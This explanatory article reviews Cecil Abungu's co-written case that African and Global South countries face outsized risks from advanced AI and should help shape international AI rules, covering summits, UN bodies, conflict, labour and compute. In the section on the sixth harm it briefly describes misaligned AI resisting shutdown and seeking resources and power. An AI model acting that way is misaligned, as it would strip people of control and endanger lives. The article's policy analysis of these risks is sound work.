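# Cecil Abungu's case for African and Global South inclusion in international AI safety

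## Abungu's work and the international bodies at issue

Cecil Abungu is a legal scholar who trained in Kenya and the United States and writes about the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains Africans to work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field's work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and since 2023 governments have set up summits, testing institutes and expert panels to deal with the risks. In papers written with various co-authors since 2023, Abungu has argued that African and other Global South countries face an outsized share of those risks, have more influence over the technology than most observers assume, and should help write the international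 rules.

### Career and writings

Abungu has a first degree in law from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard Law School, and is now a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, the Institute for Law and AI's online profile, also lists the ILINA post and a research affiliation with the institute. An older profile, CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds a lectureship at Strathmore and an advisory role at the AI Futures Fellowship. LawAI's current page doesn't mention the lectureship, the advisory role or the Cambridge centre, so those ties may have lapsed.

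The newer profile lists legal liability for advanced AI first among Abungu's research interests. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Abungu has posted arguments against strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if no one proved fault. Another post argues that the United States could be breaching international law by failing to take serious action on AI. Abungu's argument for inclusion is separate from this work and appears in five co-written texts.

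Abungu's case starts with *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023). All three were at ILINA, and according to their authorship note they contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. They found that most work on catastrophic AI risk assumed that only the United States, China and Europe matter to it, and they challenged that assumption. As one sign of it, they cited a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, by their account the field's leading grant-maker by far, preferred policy specialists on the US, the EU, the UK and China. One round of job adverts is weak evidence about a whole field, though it does show which regions this funder prioritized.

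*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* cited others' arguments that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and asked the reader to grant that the idea is plausible instead of arguing for it. A reader who won't grant this has little reason to accept the rest of the paper, although the later texts assume less. The paper ended by disclaiming the view that preventing such a catastrophe is obviously the most significant problem anyone could work on, and by calling for research into why countries like India should be concerned about it at all.

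*Voice and Access in AI*, an October 2024 white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about how what it calls the "Global AI Majority" takes part in developing and governing AI. Abungu was one of its twelve authors and is listed seventh, with Adan first, in the reference list of *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) appeared two months after the white paper and provided the research that the 2023 paper had called for. It sets out six risks, from economic decline to AI systems that escape human control. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it. Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA fellow, are listed as lead authors in a group of five, so of the later texts, this paper is probably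 the best guide to what Abungu thinks.

In 2025 the focus of Abungu's work narrowed from the Global South to Africa. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a brief for the Brookings Institution in Washington, called for home-grown expertise and a working group under the Africa AI Council, a new continental coordinating body. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) followed three months later. Abungu is the twenty-second of its 25 authors, so the paper should not be taken as a statement of Abungu's personal views.

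These five sources are also not independent. Adan co-wrote three of the texts and Joanna Wiaterek two, so agreement among the texts adds less weight than the number of names would suggest.

### The case in three steps

Taken together, the texts make an argument about exposure, influence and capacity.

- **Exposure.** Advanced AI, built mostly elsewhere, would do disproportionate damage in countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour.
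- **Influence.** Some of these countries can affect whether dangerous AI comes into existence. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe four routes, three of which run through the way companies build and adapt models and one through multilateral negotiation.
- **Capacity.** To protect themselves and to use what influence they have, these countries need researchers, local evidence, testing methods and institutions, and African countries in particular are short of them.

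The texts covered these steps in a different order, with influence in 2023, exposure in 2024 and capacity in 2025. The steps may also not all apply to the same country, which might have plenty of influence but little exposure, or be badly exposed but have no influence. In the latter case, the argument for giving it a seat would have to rest on fairness or on what its people know about local harms. Whether a country fits all three steps depends a good deal on how the papers define their terms.

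### What "highly capable AI" and "Global South" cover

Abungu usually calls the future systems at issue "highly capable AI", a term whose meaning changed between 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues adopted three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The system must outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans based on a model of the real world, and have "strategic awareness". For Carlsmith, this last condition means roughly that the system can work out what gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings would let it do.

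In the CIGI paper, Abungu and colleagues' definition required only that a system perform economically valuable tasks at or above the human level. The definition no longer included pursuing long-term goals with little supervision, though they still thought such systems would probably do this. They expected such systems within five to ten years, or between 2029 and 2034.

The 2023 definition suits a single danger, misaligned AI, which pursues goals at odds with human values or with its developers' intentions. Abungu and his co-authors treat this as a global catastrophic risk, one that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. The looser 2024 definition also covers economic, military and political harms that need no misalignment. For example, a system that handles telemarketing and IT support as well as a trained employee, but never forms a plan of its own, would come much closer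 to the 2024 definition than to the 2023 one. It could still ruin a town that depends on outsourced office work. In 2024, Abungu and his co-authors also conceded that current systems had a fair chance of producing some version of these harms, and held that future systems would make them much worse.

The definition of the "Global South" also changed. The term generally covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The 2023 paper names India, Singapore and Brazil as examples of countries that could be influential. A footnote in the later CIGI paper excludes Singapore, China, Hong Kong and Macau from the group, which it puts at more than 130 countries.

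Each choice makes sense for its own paper. Singapore is rich, hosts data centres and has a capable state, so it is a natural example of influence and a poor example of vulnerability. But anyone who combines the two papers into one argument has to drop Singapore from the half about influence, which weakens that half. The opening statement of the 2023 thesis names no African country. How far claims about India or Brazil apply to Kenya or Malawi is an open question that carries over to the African texts of 2025.

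### The bodies that Africa might join, or has joined

The best-known international process is the series of AI summits, where heads of government, ministers and company executives agree on voluntary statements. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration with 25 other countries and the European Union. Abungu, Malonza and Adan were finishing their paper around the time of the Bletchley summit and mention it in a footnote as one sign of the sudden official interest.

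By the New Delhi summit, people from this circle were running their own sessions. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) records a roundtable on 20 February, the week of the summit, about what safe AI would mean for Africa. Michelle Malonza co-moderated it, and the panel included Chinasa Okolo, co-author of the Brookings brief, and Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology. Thigo also spoke at the launch of a research network, as did Chenai Chair, who directs an African language hub. Digital Watch covers the launch in *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

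The Bletchley governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report gives policymakers shared evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Kimaiyo wrote in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, published in Kenya's *Standard*. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each nominated an adviser to the first edition.

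AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, although many people still use the old name. Orembo (2026), who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, uses the old name in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* and counts Kenya's membership as an encouraging first step. However, the institutes get access to models before release only through voluntary arrangements with the companies, so membership alone does not let Kenya test anything.

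The United Nations created two bodies under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss the technology. Neither can make or enforce rules. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes much of the CIGI paper's material on armed conflict.

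The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. That is close to Abungu's own conclusion, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had just voted against the body meant to provide that inclusion.

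Eight of the 40 people on the UN's *Panel Members* page come from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is a fifth of the seats, about Africa's share of the world's population, and Okolo called it better than expected at the February roundtable. But members serve in a personal capacity, and four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. One of the four, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, is a professor in Luxembourg and a co-author of the *African Agenda* paper. Bissyandé told AI4D (2026), a network of African research labs, that "AI governance without the Global South is incomplete governance". Okolo works in the UN office that helps coordinate the panel's secretariat. So the people around Abungu already have some access to the panel, regardless of how much African governments have.

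The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. According to Orembo, the safety session dealt mostly with making national frameworks compatible. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and a delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Days earlier, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) had described the region as still "largely excluded from multilateral governance initiatives". That description is compatible with the region's eight seats out of 40 because the bodies do different things. Every African state may speak at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue makes no rules, and Kenya was the only African founding member of the network that works out how to test models.

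In its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, the Global Center on AI Governance, where the *African Agenda* paper's lead authors work, asked for the Dialogue to set up region-by-region reviews of the evidence, led by the scientific panel. This was a more modest request than asking for rules.

On 2 July the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched another body, the forty-member AI for Good Global Commission (Munga 2026, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*). One of the commission's main priorities is closing the digital gap. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it, and ITWeb Africa's *Kagame co-chairs global AI commission* lists the African Union, Rwanda, Namibia and Nigeria among those with representatives, along with Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. Rwanda and Nigeria were already at Bletchley,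 though Namibia was not. Africa has so far relied heavily on three of its 54 states to represent it.

Technical standards bodies get less attention but may matter as much, because regulators and large buyers often adopt their documents in full. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run the main international committee for AI, and countries take part through their national standards bodies. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has since launched its own AI standards centre, partly to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments.

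Kenya has begun to help draft international declarations as well as sign them. In September 2026 Thigo announced that Kenya was working with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) emphasizes protecting children, which is a different concern from the highly capable AI that Abungu and his co-authors want governments to worry about.

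## Why Global South countries have a stake in advanced AI

In a 2024 CIGI paper written for Global South governments, Abungu and colleagues concede that poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these countries' attention and money. They argue that the same problems give these countries more reason than most to worry about highly capable AI.

The argument for each of the six harms is that AI will gain an ability that bears on a weakness a country already has, and that this weakness will make the damage worse. A sceptic can doubt that AI will gain the ability, or that the weakness is greater in the Global South than elsewhere. Only the second doubt is easy to check today, and the claim that the Global South is weaker holds up much better for some of the six harms than for others.

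### Cheap labour loses its value

Many poorer countries have grown by exporting goods and services produced by low-paid workers. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could take this advantage away. Companies in rich countries would bring home and automate the IT support and telemarketing they now send abroad. Factory work would follow as robots improved. The exporting countries would lose income and some of their industry, while most of the productivity gains would go to the countries that develop the AI.

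This harm is arguably the most specific to the Global South of the six. Office workers in Ohio could lose their jobs to AI too, but the United States can tax the companies that profit, while Kenya has no claim on a foreign company that stops outsourcing there. Still, the argument rests mostly on economists' projections and assumes that AI will be cheap as well as capable.

### Deadlier wars

Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could make wars more frequent and more destructive. A leader who sends machines instead of soldiers faces less opposition at home. Automatic aiming gives untrained fighters the skill of trained ones, and autonomous drones let a small group mount a large attack. Attackers also become harder to trace. Two automated systems could respond to each other's mistakes with a series of strikes before anyone intervenes. Highly capable AI would strengthen all these effects and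 might help people without scientific training make biological weapons.

These countries are vulnerable here because they are already so often at war. The paper cites counts from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) of around 31 conflicts involving a government in Africa in 2020, the continent's peak, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. In the latest edition of the same survey, *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving a government worldwide in 2025, the most since 1946, and 75 between non-state groups.

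Africa still had the most conflicts of both kinds, according to PRIO. But Africanews (2026) puts Africa's number of conflicts involving a government at 29, slightly below the 2020 peak, while the Middle East had its highest number ever and Asia its highest since the mid-1990s. So the Global South is more exposed, as Abungu and colleagues claimed, but large wars also happen elsewhere, and the war in Ukraine was one of the three that raised the death toll most.

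Abungu and colleagues argue that poor governments and rebel groups could get AI weapons even if they lack the expertise and computing power to build them. Foreign powers already arm the sides they favour. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all face accusations of supplying Sudan's warring parties, and China has reportedly sent drones to the Congolese government. Fighters can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers. Prices also tend to fall, as they did for drones.

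The spread of drones since then supports this reply. By July 2025, at least 31 African countries had acquired military drones and armed groups in nine had used them, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts*. Turkey was the largest supplier. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the first documented drone strike by an armed group came only in September 2023. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 incidents that took place in seven countries between then and July 2026. They found that one group could now adopt a capability as little as two months after another.

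Sudan has suffered most. From January to October 2026 the UN Human Rights Office confirmed the deaths of more than 2,230 civilians there, over 1,630 of them in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Conflict monitors cited in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) say that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology. Networks linked to the UAE supply its rival, the Rapid Support Forces, through other countries in the region. Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that foreign weapons and technology were helping to sustain the war.

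However, this evidence shows how advanced weapons reach poor war zones and shows little about what highly capable AI would add there. Tombe and Kilungu (2026) write in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, that the drones commonly used in Africa are semi-autonomous. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organization, reports that AI-enabled swarms have made coordinated strikes in Sudan with minimal human oversight, but the UN office's summary of the drone war doesn't mention AI. In March 2026, separatists in Mali sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Press reports called it a swarm, but Lyammouri and Milnes point out that it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires drones that are autonomous and communicate in flight.

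Part of the access objection also still holds. A drone's effect depends on trained crews and reliable maintenance, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, and a foreign supplier can't ship those with the drone. AI could replace some of the training by doing the aiming and steering. But armed groups in the Sahel are already gaining skill without AI. Lyammouri and Milnes classed about 71% of operators as basic in 2024 and 43% in 2025. They think the supply of drones, rather than ability, is probably what limits these groups now.

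### Authoritarian rule and manipulation

Repressive governments have always needed people to watch, censor and shoot, and those people sometimes refuse. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would make such governments less dependent on them. Software agents could track dissidents and block criticism indefinitely at little cost, and autonomous weapons would not disobey out of conscience. They think Global South countries are especially exposed because their courts, civil society groups and data-protection laws are often too weak to resist, and because most have a history of autocracy. By 1980, for instance, about 25 of 45 African countries had been through one-party or military rule. They go too far when they call it "infinitely likely" that later leaders will feel emboldened to behave the same way, since, as they acknowledge, many of these countries have since democratized.

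Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024 give some idea of what AI adds in practice. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of pro-government accounts that posted duplicate text and AI-generated images, some of them hinting at Russian meddling. Protesters used AI too, including a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. The worst of the state's response involved very little AI and was mostly the result of weak institutions. The government ordered an internet shutdown, Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025.

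Abungu and colleagues worry that AI systems could manipulate users by knowing their personal details and talking so naturally that users treat them as friends. They think people in the Global South are easier to manipulate, because surveys find more trust in AI there and because average schooling is lower. The evidence for this is thin. One of the four high-trust countries in a survey they rely on is China, which they exclude from the Global South. To link education with resistance to misinformation, they cite a pilot study of attitudes to COVID-19 measures in Britain.

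Recent cases look more like ordinary propaganda. Tombe and Kilungu report that after Ethiopia inaugurated a huge dam in September 2025, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire Eritrea's port of Assab. They worry that such material could inflame an unstable region. This kind of propaganda doesn't depend on special trust in AI, and nationalist appeals work on educated audiences too.

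### Western values and misaligned systems

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, where some parts of the world are heavily over-represented. They then adjust the models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them on people's judgements of which answers are better. Abungu and colleagues argue that both steps build in Western values. In one study they cite, answers became far more secular between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers attributed the change to RLHF. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt such systems, people may have to live with foreign norms and could gradually take them on as their own. AI might also help save dying languages, but Abungu and colleagues reply that a culture can survive and still be subordinate.

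They also doubt that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on local data would solve the problem, because it is "exceedingly hard" to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. They cite no evidence for this claim, which matters because if local developers can change a model's values cheaply, a country with enough money and skills could fix cultural subordination at home.

The last harm is mass death, possibly up to human extinction, from misaligned AI. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or human raters may reward bad behaviour without noticing. A system pursuing the wrong goal might then resist shutdown and seek resources and power. Nothing in this mechanism makes people in the Global South more likely to die than people elsewhere, but Abungu and colleagues give two good reasons for Global South countries to want a say. They argue that deaths in these countries would be particularly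 unjust if other countries had built the technology and taken most of the benefit, and that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions.

How much a country needs its own seat in negotiations depends partly on whether others share its interests. A Global South government wants the same thing as everyone else on misalignment, and would benefit if other governments did the work competently. The same is largely true of manipulation. But others have little reason to represent its interests on labour and culture. War and repression fall in between, because the dangers exist everywhere but are worse where fighting is common or courts are weak.

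### Why act before the systems arrive

Abungu and colleagues think a government that accepted all six harms would largely fail to prevent them if it waited to regulate the systems until they existed. Users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and even China's firewall doesn't stop them completely. Restricting the computing that runs the models would also be hard, because a government would struggle to identify the right data centres, which may be abroad. Africa has only 2% of the world's data centres, according to Tombe and Kilungu. Regulators are also short of money and expertise. Abungu and colleagues conclude that countries must press for changes while developers are still building the systems.

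This holds for some of the harms. No law in Ghana can stop a British company from automating its call centre, or make an American developer align its models. But a country can ban its own police from using a model for surveillance without blocking the model. If the government is the abuser, influence over foreign developers may not help much, and an independent court would help citizens more.

The weakest point in this argument is Abungu and colleagues' claim that, to their knowledge, no Global South regulator had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. That was too strong even in December 2024. In July of that year, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI or face a daily fine. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them opt out. The case was about training data, so a narrow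 reading of "use of AI" might exclude it, but the regulator did get a leading developer to change its conduct. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, because people were using it to make sexualized images of others without their consent.

Most African regulators are in a weaker position. Only 26.8% of the states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Tombe and Kilungu add that the independent oversight bodies the African Union's AI strategy calls for don't yet exist. So the general point about capacity is right for much of Africa, though not for the whole Global South.

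### Frontier risks or everyday harms

Orembo argues that the international agenda focuses too much on frontier AI. In Orembo's view, some risks come from a model's own capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons, but others arise when an institution uses a system, and these are the more immediate threat for millions of Africans. A credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, or a welfare system may give people no way to appeal. The UN scientific panel's preliminary report included cases of machines mistranslating antibiotics as insecticides. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause this kind of harm, because the tests seldom cover the languages and settings in which people will use it. Orembo adds that safeguards such as transparency reports depend on courts, regulators and a free press that can act on them. Anthony, Sharma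 and Noor (2024) made a similar complaint in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, that international AI governance relies on assumptions from better-resourced countries.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Orembo calls the frontier concerns "legitimate", and in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan had declined to rank catastrophe above every other problem. Orembo would also blame several of the harms in the CIGI paper, including surveillance, on how institutions use AI.

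They do disagree about priorities. Abungu and colleagues insist that highly capable AI needs attention of its own, beyond serious work on AI in general. Yet they also say that these governments have few experts and many other priorities, so every official who studies future systems is one fewer to deal with loans and welfare claims. Orembo is probably right that a national regulator should spend most of its time on everyday harms, because they are already here and it can do something about them. But a few officials can still follow frontier AI, and domestic regulation can't replace the work they would do abroad.

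### Action at home or abroad

Other writers put more weight on domestic policy than the CIGI paper does. Tombe and Kilungu call global governance critical but insufficient, because people experience AI's harms locally and enforcing any rules takes strong national institutions. Podar's (2025) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, describes national safeguards as "a final line of defense" in case governments weaken or abandon global agreements. Podar adds that few people work on AI policy in these countries, so even a small contribution can make a difference.

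Abungu and colleagues recommend national policies and laws, among other measures, but they expect purely domestic efforts to have "limited usefulness". That looks too pessimistic after the Brazilian case, although Meta could hardly leave a country of more than 200 million people. A small country like Lesotho would have had less success, and such countries may get results only by acting together.

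The Stimson brief also contains reasons not to rely on domestic institutions alone. Tombe and Kilungu describe the state as misusing AI in both of their main cases, Kenya and Ethiopia, and a government that misuses AI has little incentive to set up an independent body to restrain itself. They also want international rules for autonomous weapons, but only 25 African states belong to the UN convention under which governments have been discussing those weapons, and the African Union did not attend its 2024 meetings.

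## How Global South countries could influence AI development and its rules

In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that at least some Global South countries can influence how AI develops, although being badly exposed to a technology doesn't in itself give a country that influence. Three of the four routes they describe depend on where companies train models, who labels their data, and whether they publish models for others to adapt. The fourth is negotiation over international rules.

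The paper opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that global AI rules will be only as strong as they are in the country or company that applies them worst. If they are right, even one country with lax rules matters, provided someone could build a dangerous model there. Someone could do so in fewer countries now than in 2023.

### Hosting the computers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that a government hosting the machines can set conditions on their use. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. Abungu, Malonza and Adan thought India and other countries might later build machines that could train highly capable AI. American companies might also rent space in large data centres abroad, since training, unlike running a chatbot, doesn't have to happen near the users. OpenAI had apparently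 trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa. Laws requiring data to stay in the country might even force companies to train models there, if the country is as large as India.

They proposed that anyone using a public supercomputer should have to report large training runs in detail and pause any run in which the model showed significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would report large runs too, and perhaps check who their customers were. For American companies training in rented facilities, they suggested random inspections and high penalties for failing to report. They conceded that American regulation would probably remain the main control on those companies.

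The authors' most outdated premise is the size of a training site. They used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts of power to train the most capable models, a threshold that 325 to 1,400 sites worldwide could meet. Some of their evidence that Global South sites qualified was weak even then. For South Africa, they cited a 10-megawatt solar farm that serves an Amazon data centre, but a solar farm's peak output is a poor measure of the size of the computers it powers.

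Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. That is a hundred times the old threshold and more than the city of San Diego draws on average. A training run needn't use a whole site, so the true minimum is lower. But it is probably rising fast, since Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

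A few Global South countries are still contenders in AI computing. In spring 2026, a campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about two-fifths of the computing capacity of the largest American site, and Batam in Indonesia had a smaller campus. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list, which doesn't claim to be complete, had no site in India or Africa. India should join it soon, so the 2023 paper was right about India, but a few years early. Google has broken ground on a $15 billion, gigawatt-scale hub in Visakhapatnam. Reliance, the Indian conglomerate whose partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia featured in the paper, plans a one-gigawatt site in the same state, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre*.

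Africa is much further from hosting a frontier site. According to McKinsey's *Building data centers for Africa’s unique market dynamics*, the continent's five largest data-centre markets have a combined capacity of under 500 megawatts, less than half that of New Carlisle. The African Mirror's *Data centres power Africa’s computing infrastructure push* reports that a 100-megawatt site in Lekki, Nigeria, was due to open in 2026. That site would have looked like a plausible frontier site in 2023, but it no longer does.

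Kenya's plan for a larger data centre has stalled because of an electricity shortage. During a state visit to Washington in May 2024, President William Ruto announced a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 would build near Nairobi. It is now unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* reports that Ruto learned one data centre would need 1,000 megawatts when Kenya had 3,000. If Kenya passed a law on inspecting frontier training runs, there would be no such runs in the country to inspect.

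### Making human feedback more expensive

The second route is through RLHF, which needs people to compare a model's answers. Abungu, Malonza and Adan pointed to Sama, a San Francisco company that OpenAI had hired for labelling work and that paid workers in Kenya around $13 to $16 a day. They reasoned that if much of this labour is in the Global South, governments there could make it more expensive by setting a higher minimum wage for labelling, requiring psychological support for workers, and taxing the contractors more. This would raise the cost of RLHF and therefore of building highly capable AI.

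This influence depends on RLHF staying important and on poor countries continuing to supply workers for it. The authors knew that developers were testing AI feedback as a substitute for human feedback, but expected people to keep a major role. They also knew that not all the work was done in poor countries. Anthropic used US-based labellers for one important study, and the more sophisticated tasks seemed to go to richer countries.

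AI companies disclose little about whom they hire, so Africa's current share of AI training work is hard to estimate, but the work continues. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyans who still do this work for low pay and have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. Sama, however, announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that by November the company was liquidating and blaming lawsuits. More than 100 former workers in Kenya's outsourcing industry are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Legal pressure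 may have helped to close Sama, but there is no sign that it slowed anyone's AI development.

Doubling the pay of 1,108 labellers on $16 a day would cost under $5 million a year, far less than the $15 billion Google is spending on its Visakhapatnam hub. The three authors conceded that leading companies might absorb the extra cost, which would leave their proposal "anodyne at best".

They don't address a worse problem, which is that the tax could discourage developers from using RLHF, by their own account arguably the best method yet found for aligning models. The tax won't stop developers who pay the higher price, and those who refuse will use less human feedback or replace it with feedback from AI, which may make their models less safe. Higher wages for labellers are still a good idea, but because they would benefit the labellers.

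A government would also have to want the tax. The authors expected resistance and suggested that donors and lenders could make aid or loans conditional on it. This proposal is odd in a paper about giving these countries more say, and a Kenyan minister would find it hard to defend after the layoffs in Nairobi.

### Adapting open-weight models

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and newer methods let them do it with very little hardware. Abungu, Malonza and Adan feared that a developer could turn someone else's highly capable open-weight model into an equally powerful but misaligned one. They acknowledged that models trained to imitate stronger ones often pick up their style but not their knowledge, though better data had narrowed the gap in some cases.

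They proposed that anyone fine-tuning the most advanced open-weight models should assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, with lighter duties for small developers. A fine-tuned model as capable as the leading ones would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release. If the assessment found severe risk, or high uncertainty about the risk, the developer would need government approval first.

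Their evidence that such releases would continue was mostly about Meta, whose leaders defended openness in 2023. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, so the condition still holds, but different companies under a different government now decide whether to release them. A plainer weakness of the rule is that, while a careful start-up in Bangalore would file its assessment, someone with bad intentions would download the same model and tell nobody. They admitted that their rules need well-resourced and efficient agencies, but argued that India and Singapore had shown they could run them, for example in policing tax compliance. But a tax office can look for income and property, whereas a person fine-tuning a model on a single machine leaves much less to find.

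All three technical routes favour the same few countries. In the 2023 index that Abungu and colleagues used to compare national AI capacity, Singapore ranked third overall and India ranked second for talent. South Africa was 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd. They gave these figures in a footnote and hoped that investment would improve them. Because their 2024 paper left Singapore out of the Global South, the technical case rests largely on India, though Malaysia is now a reasonable addition.

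### What poorer countries won in earlier negotiations

Countries with few or no data centres can still negotiate over AI rules. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that poorer countries have shaped both the design of international rules and the way governments apply them, and that, by analogy, they could do the same for AI.

Their nuclear example is the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly Global South states that stood outside the Cold War blocs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now and forbids them to the rest. The authors say the movement used the treaty's review conferences to attack this inequality and "significantly democratized" the treaty. This is too generous, because nobody has amended the treaty's text and all five states still have their weapons. The movement did have real leverage in 1995, when the treaty would have lapsed unless a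 majority of its members extended it, and the members won a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles along with the extension.

In the climate example, developing countries had long held that rich ones should do more to cut emissions, because they had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it. The UN climate convention calls this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". At the Paris conference in 2015, India, the world's third-largest emitter, insisted on the principle and argued that it needed coal to reduce poverty. The final agreement says that developed countries should take the lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, and only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time.

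The third case began with trade rules from the 1990s that required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health should come before patents. In June 2001 the African Group at the World Trade Organization (WTO), joined by India, Brazil and others, submitted a paper on the subject. Ministers meeting in Doha that November confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and decide for itself the grounds for doing so. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import cheap copies made under such licences.

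These are real achievements, and the Doha one helped save lives. But in the climate and medicines cases, developing countries won looser obligations for themselves. Abungu, Malonza and Adan want these countries to help secure strict rules on AI, which is closer to what the Non-Aligned Movement wanted from the nuclear powers and mostly didn't get.

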